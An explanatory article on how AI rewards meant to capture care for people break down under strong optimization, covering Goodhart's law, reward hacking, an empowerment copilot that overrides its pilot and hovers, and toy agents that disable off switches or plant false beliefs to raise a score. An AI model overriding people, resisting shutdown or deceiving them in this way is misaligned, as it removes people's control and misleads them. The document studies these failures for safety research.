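# How AI objectives meant to capture care for others fail under strong optimization

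## What a care proxy is and how optimizing it can go wrong

A care proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward an AI system for increasing, in place of the good of the person or agent they want it to help (the beneficiary). A bystander is anyone else who shares the environment. Designers use proxies because a program can count clicks, correct answers or the rooms a person can reach from where they stand, but it can't directly measure whether the person is better off. People themselves often can't tell until years later.

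*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that the gap between the reward designers write and what they intend is "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering". Designers cannot write a reward that covers every situation, just as an employer and a worker cannot write a contract that does. People get by with incomplete contracts because they share a sense of which acts are wrong and count that against doing them, even when no clause mentions them. A machine that maximizes a reward counts only what the reward includes.

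Researchers have tried rewarding AI systems for five main proxies for care. The first is the empowerment of the person being helped, which is roughly the number of different futures that person can choose between. The second is the achievement of the person's goal, which the system infers by finding the goal that best explains their actions, a method called inverse planning. The third is fairness, encouraged by a penalty on differences between agents' payoffs. The fourth is influence, meaning how much the system's actions change what another agent does. The fifth is the person's success at the task in hand, as when a student gives the right answer. Each proxy ordinarily goes along with the person's good, which is why researchers proposed it. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) makes a more ambitious proposal. It defines care as concern for the relief of stress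 and treats it as the driver of intelligence itself, which raises the question of how to formalize it.

### Agents, rewards and bits

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. An agent is anything that chooses actions. The state is the situation the agent faces. For a kitchen robot, the state includes where the cups are, where the person is, and whether the stove is on. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is the score for a state or an action, and the agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

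How much reward an agent can collect depends on its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward more the further in the future it lies. The horizon is about ten steps with a factor of 0.9 and about a hundred with 0.99.

Researchers measure some care proxies, empowerment above all, with mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

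I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle it, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a person has four buttons, each of which always opens its own door, and presses each equally often. Someone who doesn't know which button was pressed needs two questions to find the open door, while someone who knows needs none, so the choice carries 2 bits. If two of the buttons open one door and the other two open another, the choice carries 1 bit. If every button opens a door at random, it carries 0 bits, even though all four doors still open sometimes. The number of bits doesn't depend on what is behind the doors or whether the person wants to go there.

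### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general worry about proxies goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin's rewording and Marilyn Strathern's popularization in the 1990s.

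Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people lump together under the law.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. A helper that picks the best-reviewed of a thousand tutors gets one who is good but was also lucky in their reviewers. If skill and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a tutor who scores 10 points above average has an expected skill only 5 points above average. This happens with every imperfect measure. But expected skill still rises with the score, so the person who gets the tutor is disappointed rather than harmed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this variant the easiest to beat, since a system can use Bayes' rule to adjust high scores downward.

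*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization pushes a proxy outside the range where anyone checked it. Three reminders a day help a forgetful patient take their pills, but at two hundred a day the patient puts the phone away in a drawer. The designer may have fitted too simple a curve to the ordinary range, or the world may work differently outside it. Either way the change can be abrupt, so *Embedded Agency* treats it as harder to predict than the effect of noise.

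In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated until somebody intervenes on the proxy. For example, contented residents of a care home press the call button less, so a helper meant to reduce calls might disconnect the button. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form metric manipulation, in which the system sets the measure directly without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a milder example of a chatbot whose longer answers score well because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for the score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

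*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second agent with its own aims. For example, a city pays a visiting service for each client who reports feeling less lonely, and the service coaches clients on how to fill in the form. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category, named after the possibly apocryphal story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. In both cases, the agent responding to the incentive exploits a way to earn the reward that whoever set it had overlooked. A designer who gives an AI system a care proxy creates the same situation, and the system may be able to raise its score by manipulating the person it is meant to help.

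### When a reward leaves something out

These mechanisms show how a proxy can fail, but not when it must. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that failure is unavoidable under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

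The simplest part of the result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly to raise a rewarded one.

The lowest value might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which it isn't. First, the possible worlds that the person finds acceptable must form a bounded region, so that changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for instance, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, a robot that keeps optimizing will eventually push the person's well-being below any given level. This happens whatever algorithm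 the robot uses and whichever attributes its objective includes, as long as some are left out.

Their example is a recommender system, the software that chooses what appears in a feed. True utility is the sum of four things its designers care about: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. Suppose, for example, that the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20, where all four stand at 5. Shifting further still increases the reward, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The total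 is then 14.1, lower than at the start, while the reward has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The theorem depends most on the assumption that everything people value competes for the same resources, but a lot of it doesn't. For example, a rested student learns more, so a tutor rewarded only for learning would still have a reason to let the student sleep. The theorem covers cases where the things left out of the reward don't help the rewarded goal in this way, or where more of them would no longer help.

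Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot can leave the attributes omitted from the reward unchanged, gains in reward are real gains, but someone has to know what must not change. Alternatively, the person can revise the reward at short intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not hinder the person from changing its reward. The last condition is hard to meet when the system's job is to act on the person.

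*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) presents a later result related to this theorem, building on an economic model of workers whose employers measure only some of their tasks. From five axioms, it derives that any optimized AI agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, and that coverage shrinks toward zero as the agent gets more tools. This is a weaker claim than saying the agent does harm, because a helper can neglect half of what someone values and still leave them better off than they would be with no helper.

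### When more optimization helps, and when it hurts

Optimizing a proxy harder does not always end badly, according to theoretical work from 2025 and 2026, which also partly explains what determines the outcome.

Majka and El-Mhamdi model the proxy as the goal plus an error and study the expected goal among cases that score above a rising threshold. If both the goal and the error follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of an independent error, each extra point on the proxy adds about 0.8 points to the expected goal. They call this benign Goodhart, because selecting on the proxy still raises the goal even though the correlation between the two falls toward zero among the top scorers. In the weak version of Goodhart's law, the expected goal stays below its maximum, and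 in the strong version it falls to its minimum.

The strong version appears when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. An extreme score is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme success. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal a hundredfold. The example is built so that large errors go together with low values of the goal, so it proves that such collapses can happen but gives little evidence of how common they are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had found a similar divide for independent errors. Bell-curve errors were nearly harmless, but errors with a thicker tail than the goal's produced a negative correlation among top scores. Nobody has measured the tails for, say, the gap between a person's options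 and a person's good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for that kind of empirical work.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible answer for a simple way of optimizing, in which a language model writes n answers and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Under the paper's conditions, the true quality plotted against n has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Once quality has peaked and started to fall, more selection will not restore it. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem allows quality to rise throughout. The proof covers selection among finished answers, and does not cover a helper that acts on someone for months.

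A care proxy can also diverge from its target by giving some credit to a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study such rewards in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their example has three states, which can be read as ordinary life (reward 0), unpleasant training (−1) and the race that the training is for (20). An attempt to leave ordinary life succeeds only one time in fifteen, and the race leads back to ordinary life. A full round takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives training a reward of 2 instead of −1, on the reasonable ground that training leads to races. Under that proxy, a full round earns about 1.3 per step and staying in training earns 2. The optimizer therefore trains forever, and the person gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average in this example. This failure requires an end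 that can be reached only rarely and a means that can be repeated at will. Options, skills and finished tasks are often such means.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) went on to ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe at any level of capability. They measure this as the mutual information, in bits, between the reward and the designer's true preferences. If the reward judges only outcomes and the agent optimizes it with full knowledge of its environment, the mutual information must exceed a bound that is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The other is the inverse of the chance that any given outcome is attainable. If that chance is one in a million, the bound is a million times larger, because the reward has to rank a vast number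 of fallback outcomes correctly. Below the bound, the agent does worse than one that acts without any information.

The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, since people plainly generalize from one case to the next. An extension lets similar outcomes share a value, though the groups remain independent of one another, and the paper argues that the bound stays enormous. A companion result depends less on this assumption. For any budget of bits, however small, some proxy leaves the designer better off than the uninformed baseline, provided the agent pursues it gently enough.

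### The test for a Goodhart failure

Optimization pressure is how hard a system pursues its proxy, and it has three sources. The first is the proxy's weight in the reward. The 2026 model of Marklund and colleagues multiplies the proxy by a single number and weighs it against a penalty for straying from a baseline policy, so a small number keeps the agent close to harmless behavior. The second is the planning horizon. Suppose a helper can give up 5 units of reward now to change a person's habits and then collect 1 extra unit every day afterwards. It will leave the habits alone if it counts three days ahead, but change them if it counts thirty. The third is capability, meaning what the system knows about its surroundings and what it can do to them. A robot with a terrible objective but random controls can't pursue that objective because it just falls over.

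A care proxy shows a Goodhart failure if it tracks the beneficiary's good under weak pressure but diverges from that good as the weight, the horizon or the capability rises.

Two other faults resemble Goodhart failure. One is omission, where the reward leaves out a value in a way that does damage at any optimization pressure. For example, a robot that carries one person's shopping can block the corridor for everyone else on its first trip. Whether a fault is omission or Goodhart failure depends on the starting point as well as the reward. In the recommender example, a feed that starts with all four attributes at 5 loses true utility from the first step, though the same reward produced real gains from the other starting point.

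A helper that misreads someone's goal after watching three actions has made a plain estimation error. It is wrong however gently it acts, and more observation will usually correct it. A constant error matters even less because it doesn't change rankings. A thermometer that reads two degrees high still ranks rooms correctly. Estimation error becomes a Goodhart failure when the system starts choosing actions because of the error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification, where a mistake that was rare before optimization becomes common after it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes a misspecified reward from reward hacking. A reward is misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. Under the formal definition the survey adopts, reward hacking begins only when optimizing the reward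 lowers the true objective.

The test requires at least two levels of optimization pressure and a measure of the person's good that is separate from the proxy, which is more than many experiments provide. An experiment at a single level can show that a helper left someone worse off, but not whether the same helper, optimized less strongly, would have done them good.

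## An empowerment-trained copilot that will not land

In a 2020 experiment, people flew a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. The researchers rewarded the copilot partly for the pilot's empowerment, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about their future states. When empowerment had a small weight in the reward, pilots landed about twice as often as with an ordinary copilot. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

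### Rewarding a helper for someone else's options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure in *Empowerment* because they wanted one utility function that would suit any body with any sensors. Engineers otherwise had to design and adjust a new one for every case. The measure is based on channel capacity, which in communications engineering is the most information a channel can carry. Empowerment treats the world as a channel, with actions as the input and the situation they lead to as the output.

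Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this into a reward for a helper. They write the empowerment of a person in state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s)

A is a sequence of T actions starting from s, S is the state at the end, and I is the mutual information between the two. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the possible sequences, so the result depends on what the person could do, not on what they actually do. In a world without chance, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the person can reach. Someone in the middle of an open floor who can step in four directions or stay put can reach five squares in one step, which gives 2.3 bits. In a corner they can reach three squares, which gives 1.6 bits, and boxed in on all sides they can reach only their own square, which gives 0 bits.

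Du and colleagues illustrate the appeal of empowerment with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so opening one of those two and the remaining door empowers the person as much as opening all four. The robot leaves the walking to the person and doesn't have to guess where they are going.

The helper's reward adds this quantity to whatever else the designers want from it:

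R = R_original + c × E(s_human)

R_original covers things like avoiding collisions. The coefficient c sets the weight of the care proxy, one of the three sources of optimization pressure.

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for a copilot that has to learn while a person plays, so Du and colleagues used an approximation. From each state, a program simulates ten random sequences of actions and measures the variance of the craft's final positions. If those positions are far apart, the state scores high. They compared this score with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum and found the same general shape, with the peak where the pendulum stands upright.

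The stand-in can still go wrong in ways that true empowerment doesn't. Variance measures distance, so two endpoints 10 meters apart score 25, while four endpoints spaced 1 meter apart offer more choice but score only 1.25. Variance also doesn't separate the effects of the person's actions from chance. A craft in a storm could end up anywhere, so it would score high even if the pilot had no control over it. Du and colleagues state that their method assumes noise that is small and the same everywhere.

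### The Lunar Lander study

The test was Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. The flags appear in a new place each time, and most people find the game very difficult. The copilot shared the controls and received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaced the player's input only when it rated that input worse than its own best choice by more than a set margin. Every copilot earned a reward for landing at the flags, and some also earned the empowerment bonus.

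Du and colleagues first trained copilots with simulated pilots. They started with a competent program, which landed 58.2% of the time on its own, and impaired it in four ways. They tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. These are the percentages of successful landings, averaged over ten runs of 100 games each:

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Ordinary copilot | Empowerment copilot |
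|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus made the largest difference for the pilot that took wrong actions. That pilot did slightly worse with an ordinary copilot than alone, probably because the copilot had to infer the destination from inputs that were often wrong.

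Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. Practice could have accounted for part of any difference in results, so the researchers varied which copilot came first. They did not tell the players how the copilots differed. Players succeeded in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies.

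Players said the empowerment copilot slowed the craft and kept it upright, which helps explain the improvement, though they lost some control over sideways movement. Nobody had programmed the copilot to do this. A slow, upright craft can reach more places than a tumbling one, so steadying it raises the empowerment score.

Players rated the empowerment copilot 4.7 on a seven-point scale for leaving them sufficient control and the ordinary one 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Ratings of whether the copilot made parts of the task easier did differ significantly. So the study gives good evidence that a small empowerment bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it did so by making them feel more in control. The meta-review of *AvE* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted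 it, also noted that the test domains were simplistic.

### Why the copilot hovers

As Du and colleagues increased the coefficient, the copilot focused more on keeping the craft steady. When the coefficient was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered, giving up the reward for landing. This is a Goodhart failure in the sense defined earlier, because landings measure success separately from the proxy, and the proxy helped at one weight but did harm at a higher one. The paper's tables give landing rates only with no bonus and with the best coefficient, so they don't show how sharply performance fell at higher coefficients.

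A simplified example shows why it happens. Suppose the craft is hovering above four pads and could reach any of them, so each step in the air is worth 2 bits. Once it has landed it can't go anywhere, so each step on the ground is worth 0 bits. Landing earns a bonus of 100, and 1,000 steps remain. If the copilot lands now, it collects 100. If it hovers until time runs out, it collects

c × 2 × 1,000 = 2,000c

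Hovering therefore wins once c exceeds 0.05. (The study's 0.001 isn't comparable, because its bonus was a variance rather than a number of bits.) With 10,000 steps left, the threshold falls to 0.005, so a longer horizon has the same effect as a larger weight.

The copilot could get even more reward by hovering for 999 steps and landing on the last one, and this would be true at any positive coefficient. Discounting removes that incentive to wait when the coefficient is small. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no time limit, landing one step later takes 0.1 off the bonus and adds 2c, so waiting is worthwhile only if c is above 0.05. Above that threshold, waiting is worthwhile at every step, so the craft never lands.

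The coefficient c at which hovering beats landing also depends on the copilot's skill. A copilot that can hover for only 50 steps before crashing would collect at most 100c, so hovering would earn more than landing only if c were above 1, even without a penalty for the crash. A more skilled copilot would fail to land at a much lower coefficient.

The copilot overrides the pilot because the two share one craft, and the ten simulated trajectories measure where the craft could go, regardless of who is steering. The copilot can therefore ignore every input from the pilot without losing any of the bonus, even though the pilot then can't use the many options the craft has in the air.

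The bonus rewards control over the craft as if it were an end, although control is a means of landing. The copilot can receive that reward at every step but can land only once. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's example of endless training for a race has the same structure.

The problem extends to any decision that closes off more options than it opens. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will then have far fewer choices of vacation, so a helper that maximized their options might interfere with the decision. The same would apply to someone who wants to sign a long lease, join a monastery or give away their savings. Each person gives up options to get something they want more, but empowerment measures only the lost options.

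Some commitments lower the score only when empowerment is measured over a short period. Medical school takes up most of a student's time for years but qualifies them for many jobs afterwards, so enrolling looks like a loss if the action sequence in the formula covers one year but may look like a gain if it covers fifteen. Designers can therefore fix some of these mistakes by using a longer period, but that wouldn't help the pilot, who wants to land and then stay on the ground.

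### Measuring empowerment from what people actually do

Channel capacity counts every option a person could use, including those they never would. Myers and colleagues replaced it with effective empowerment, which they compute from the person's actual behavior:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected sum over t of γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, a_t is the human's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead that state tends to be and also gives less weight to later steps in the sum.

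The person from the earlier example, whose four buttons open four different doors, has a capacity of 2 bits. If they only use two of the buttons, equally often, their effective empowerment for that choice is 1 bit. A helper gains nothing by keeping the other two doors working, which is sensible if the person has no interest in them. But a person who always presses the same button scores 0 bits, even if it opens the door they want, because the measure only detects influence when behavior varies.

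To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train a neural network to recognize which future states really follow from a given situation, both with and without the person's action as input. Suppose the person reaches the stove 80% of the time after turning left but only 20% of the time overall. Reaching the stove is four times as likely after a left turn, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so that outcome counts as 2 bits in the average. The helper's reward at each step is an estimate of this kind, and the helper learns by trial and error to increase its total reward.

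They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players standing in for the person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 when the helper was trained with the new method, 69 when it acted at random and 5 when it was trained on Du and colleagues' variance measure. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the corresponding scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. Training on the variance measure had helped steady a spacecraft, but in the cramped kitchen it produced a far worse score than acting at random, so its success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

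In a different test, the helper moved blocks out of a simulated person's way, and a version with a longer horizon (a discount factor of 0.9) did much better than one that considered only the immediate reward. This fits the account of hovering, since a person can walk to a square on an open floor without giving up other options. The experiments included no commitments like landing and no real people.

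Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects effective empowerment to how well the person does. They assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but make mistakes, with a number β that measures how reliably they choose well. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, then

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. Turned around, this says that J is at least (e/β)√E. With β at 5 and effective empowerment at 0.25, for example, average reward is at least 0.27. Myers and colleagues believe it is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward.

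The theorem gives a minimum for the person's average reward, and that minimum rises with empowerment. Low empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that the person is doing badly. A pilot who has landed safely has an empowerment of 0, so the theorem guarantees only that the pilot's average reward is at least 0, which is true but not informative.

The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that are less plausible when commitments are irreversible. The first is that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly, so that no state is more likely than any other to be the one they want. Suppose there are a thousand possible goals and only one requires a permanent commitment. A helper that blocks that commitment loses at most a thousandth of the average. If most people want that one thing, the helper fails most people, yet its average under the uniform assumption still looks excellent. Myers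 and colleagues point out that the argument can be adapted to other spreads of goals, but only with a correction that gives more weight to more likely states. The designers would then have to know which states those are, and one of the main attractions of empowerment was that it avoided the need for that kind of knowledge.

The second assumption is that every state is reachable, which the paper defines as having some chance of occurring from the starting point. A craft above two pads meets that condition, since it could land on either. But the proof uses a stronger condition, that in the long run it no longer matters where the person started or what they did. If landing is permanent, the pilot's choice of pad determines where the craft stays, and that step of the proof fails. The step would hold in a game that restarts at a random position after each landing, but people can't restart after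 having a child, selling a house or losing a leg.

Later work has applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for training an assistant on existing text alone, so that it completes routine work and hands control back when an important decision comes up, the opposite of what the hovering copilot did. On difficult coding problems, the method nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate, with an average increase of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. The paper also reports a study with 18 people. Programmers can undo most of their edits, though, so coding gives little indication of how such an assistant would handle an irreversible decision.

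### Counting the goals a person can reliably reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the aim of empowering people but replace the measure. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals and doesn't allow for human error. Their alternative asks, for each goal a person might have, how likely they are to achieve it. For a goal g, which is simply a set of states the person might want the world to be in, the person's capability is

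C(s) = 1 if s is in g
C(s) = γ × expected value of C at the next state, otherwise

It is 0 if everything ends before the person gets there. In other words, C is the probability of reaching the goal, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, gives more credit for goals a person can reliably achieve. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Two certain goals then give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, although the expected number of successes is two in both cases.

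This measure deals with one part of the hovering problem. Heitzig and Potham calculate C from what the robot will actually do as well as what the person does, so the copilot gets credit for the pilot's options only if the pilot can use them. If a copilot would never let the pilot land, the pilot's capability for every pad is 0, and hovering above four pads earns the copilot no credit.

But using an option can still lower the score. Suppose a family could visit any of 50 places or have a child, but could visit only 10 places with a child. If each of these counts as one goal and is certain to succeed, the family's power is log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, before the child is born and log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, afterward. A helper that made it impossible for them to have a child would lower their power to log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. They would lose 0.03 bits a year at first but avoid losing about 2.2 bits a year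 later. A helper that considers only the family's present power would leave the choice open, but one that also counts their power in later years would score higher by taking it away.

The result depends on counting each destination as a separate goal. If "a good vacation" were a single goal, having a child would barely reduce the family's power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure when some goals come in many more variations than others. They offer a version that treats every state of the world as a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

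### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham work out what an agent with this objective would do in several small examples. The agent's full objective also combines power across people and over time, and it favors higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest. In the first example, the agent decides how many options to offer someone. The person wants one of k options and chooses with reliability β, so their chance of picking the right one is

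C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Every option is equally likely to be the one they want, so their power is log₂(k × C^ζ), or

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1)

A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the last one. The best length is where the two effects balance, at 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ at 2, someone with β at 2 should get about 6 options, and a more reliable chooser with β at 3 should get about 19. For the first person, 2 options give 0.63 bits of power, 6 give 1.09 and 20 give 0.65. With 100 options, their power falls to −1.05 bits, because they rarely find what they want. Channel capacity keeps rising, from 2.6 bits with 6 options to 6.6 bits with 100, so an agent maximizing it would offer as many options as possible.

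The best menu is still surprisingly long, at 6 options, and the person picks the wrong one 40% of the time. For very reliable choosers, the formula extends the menu until they are wrong about half the time. The designers choose ζ, which determines how many mistakes a person should put up with in exchange for more choice. Setting it to 3 would cut the first person's menu to about 3 options and their errors to about 21%.

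In another example, a person can order the agent to do A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The agent chooses in advance how many times in a row the person must give the same order before it acts. If the orders differ, they start again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891 if the agent acts on the first order. Requiring one confirmation raises this to 0.964, because the agent then does the wrong thing only if the person makes the same mistake twice. Requiring two confirmations lowers it to 0.958, because the person waits longer and has to start again more often. Requiring the same order twenty times lowers it to about 0.35. So the agent asks for one confirmation and then obeys. An agent that never obeyed would leave the person unable to achieve either goal, and it would get no credit for offering the choice.

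Obedience is easier to obtain in this example because the agent has bound itself to act once it receives the required confirmations, and because it cares only about the person's power at the moment it sets the rule. Heitzig and Potham point out that delaying an irreversible action lets the person keep the power to change their mind. An agent that valued this future power, and hadn't bound itself to act, would have a reason to ask again after the last confirmation, which is a mild form of hovering.

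They also consider whether the agent would let a person switch it off. In their example, the agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button gives the person another choice, worth 1 bit, but pressing the button stops the agent from helping. For most settings, the agent disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button enabled unless it expects the person to press it too often or its help is too valuable to interrupt.

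When the person has a lot of power in either case, the agent leaves the pause button enabled only if the chance of a pause at each step, multiplied by the bits of power its help provides, is less than about 1. The more useful the agent is, the lower the chance of a pause at which it disables the button. If its help is worth 10 bits, it does so once it expects a pause more than about one step in ten, and at 100 bits the threshold falls to about one step in a hundred.

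Heitzig and Potham describe these examples as toy models. Each has a handful of states and at most one person, and the agent already has a model of how that person behaves. They haven't yet tested the objective with real people or in a large environment, and they call for independent attempts to make it fail.

Heitzig and Potham's own list of possible side effects includes an agent that sometimes refuses to let people pause or destroy it and one that gains more power than the people it helps. It might, for instance, do research and share findings that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other's behavior. Suppose two neighbors would both benefit from sharing a well, but each expects the other to take too much. The agent could increase their power by convincing each that the other will hold back, even if that isn't true. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing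 differences between what people believe about others and what the agent predicts.

They say it isn't clear whether these side effects are undesirable, because the agent would produce them only when they increased human power as the objective measures it. This is a good defense only if the measure is right, since the copilot also hovered only when hovering increased the score.

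## Helpers that infer a goal and may steer people toward goals that are easy to infer

A helper rewarded for empowerment can hover forever because its reward doesn't depend on where the pilot wants to land. A goal-inference helper instead estimates a person's goal from their actions, a method called inverse planning, and then acts to achieve it. It would help the pilot land, as long as it guessed the right pad.

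A helper that infers a person's goal can guess wrong. In one simulation by Du and colleagues, wrong guesses left the person stuck in half of the trials. Such a helper might also raise its success rate by steering people toward goals it can easily recognize. The argument for this second risk holds under certain conditions, but no published experiment appears to have shown a helper doing this.

### Working back from actions to goals

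Inverse planning began as a theory of how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, start from a model that predicts what someone with a given goal will do, on the assumption that people tend to act rationally. They then run the model backward with Bayes' rule:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is how likely the observer thought goal g was before seeing action a, and P(a | g) is how likely someone with that goal would be to take that action. The denominator sums over every candidate goal so that the beliefs add up to 1.

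The observer needs a rule for P(a | g). If the observer assumed perfect rationality, a single misstep would rule out the person's true goal for good. The usual choice is therefore a noisily rational person, the Boltzmann-rational model that Myers and colleagues assumed in their theorem on empowerment:

P(a | g) = e^(βQ(a, g)) / Σ e^(βQ(a′, g))

Q(a, g) is how much action a is worth to someone with goal g, and β is how reliably the person picks the better action.

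Suppose someone stands in a hallway with the kitchen to the left and the study to the right, and a helper considers each room equally likely to be the person's goal. A step toward the goal is worth 1, a step away is worth 0, and β is 1, so the person steps toward the goal 73% of the time. After one step to the left, the helper assigns a 73% probability to the kitchen being the goal. After two steps the probability is 88%, and after three it is 95%. If β were 3, a single step would raise it to 95%.

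If both rooms are at the far end of the same hallway, every step toward them fits both goals equally well, and the belief stays at 50% until the person reaches the doors. So a goal is easy to infer if the actions that lead to it soon differ from the actions that lead elsewhere. A common goal is also easier to infer. If the person goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten, one step toward the study only lowers the belief in the kitchen from 90% to 77%. If a goal isn't on the list of candidates, its P(g) is 0 and no action can raise it.

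In three later experiments, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes and compared their guesses about the agents' goals with the predictions of several such models. *Action understanding as inverse planning* reports that the results support the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way. This is evidence about how observers infer goals, but a helper also depends on the separate assumption that the people it observes behave as its model expects.

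### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned goal inference into a definition of helping. In their game, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human wants, which only the human knows. When the robot sees someone head for the coffee machine, it is therefore meant to aim for that person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

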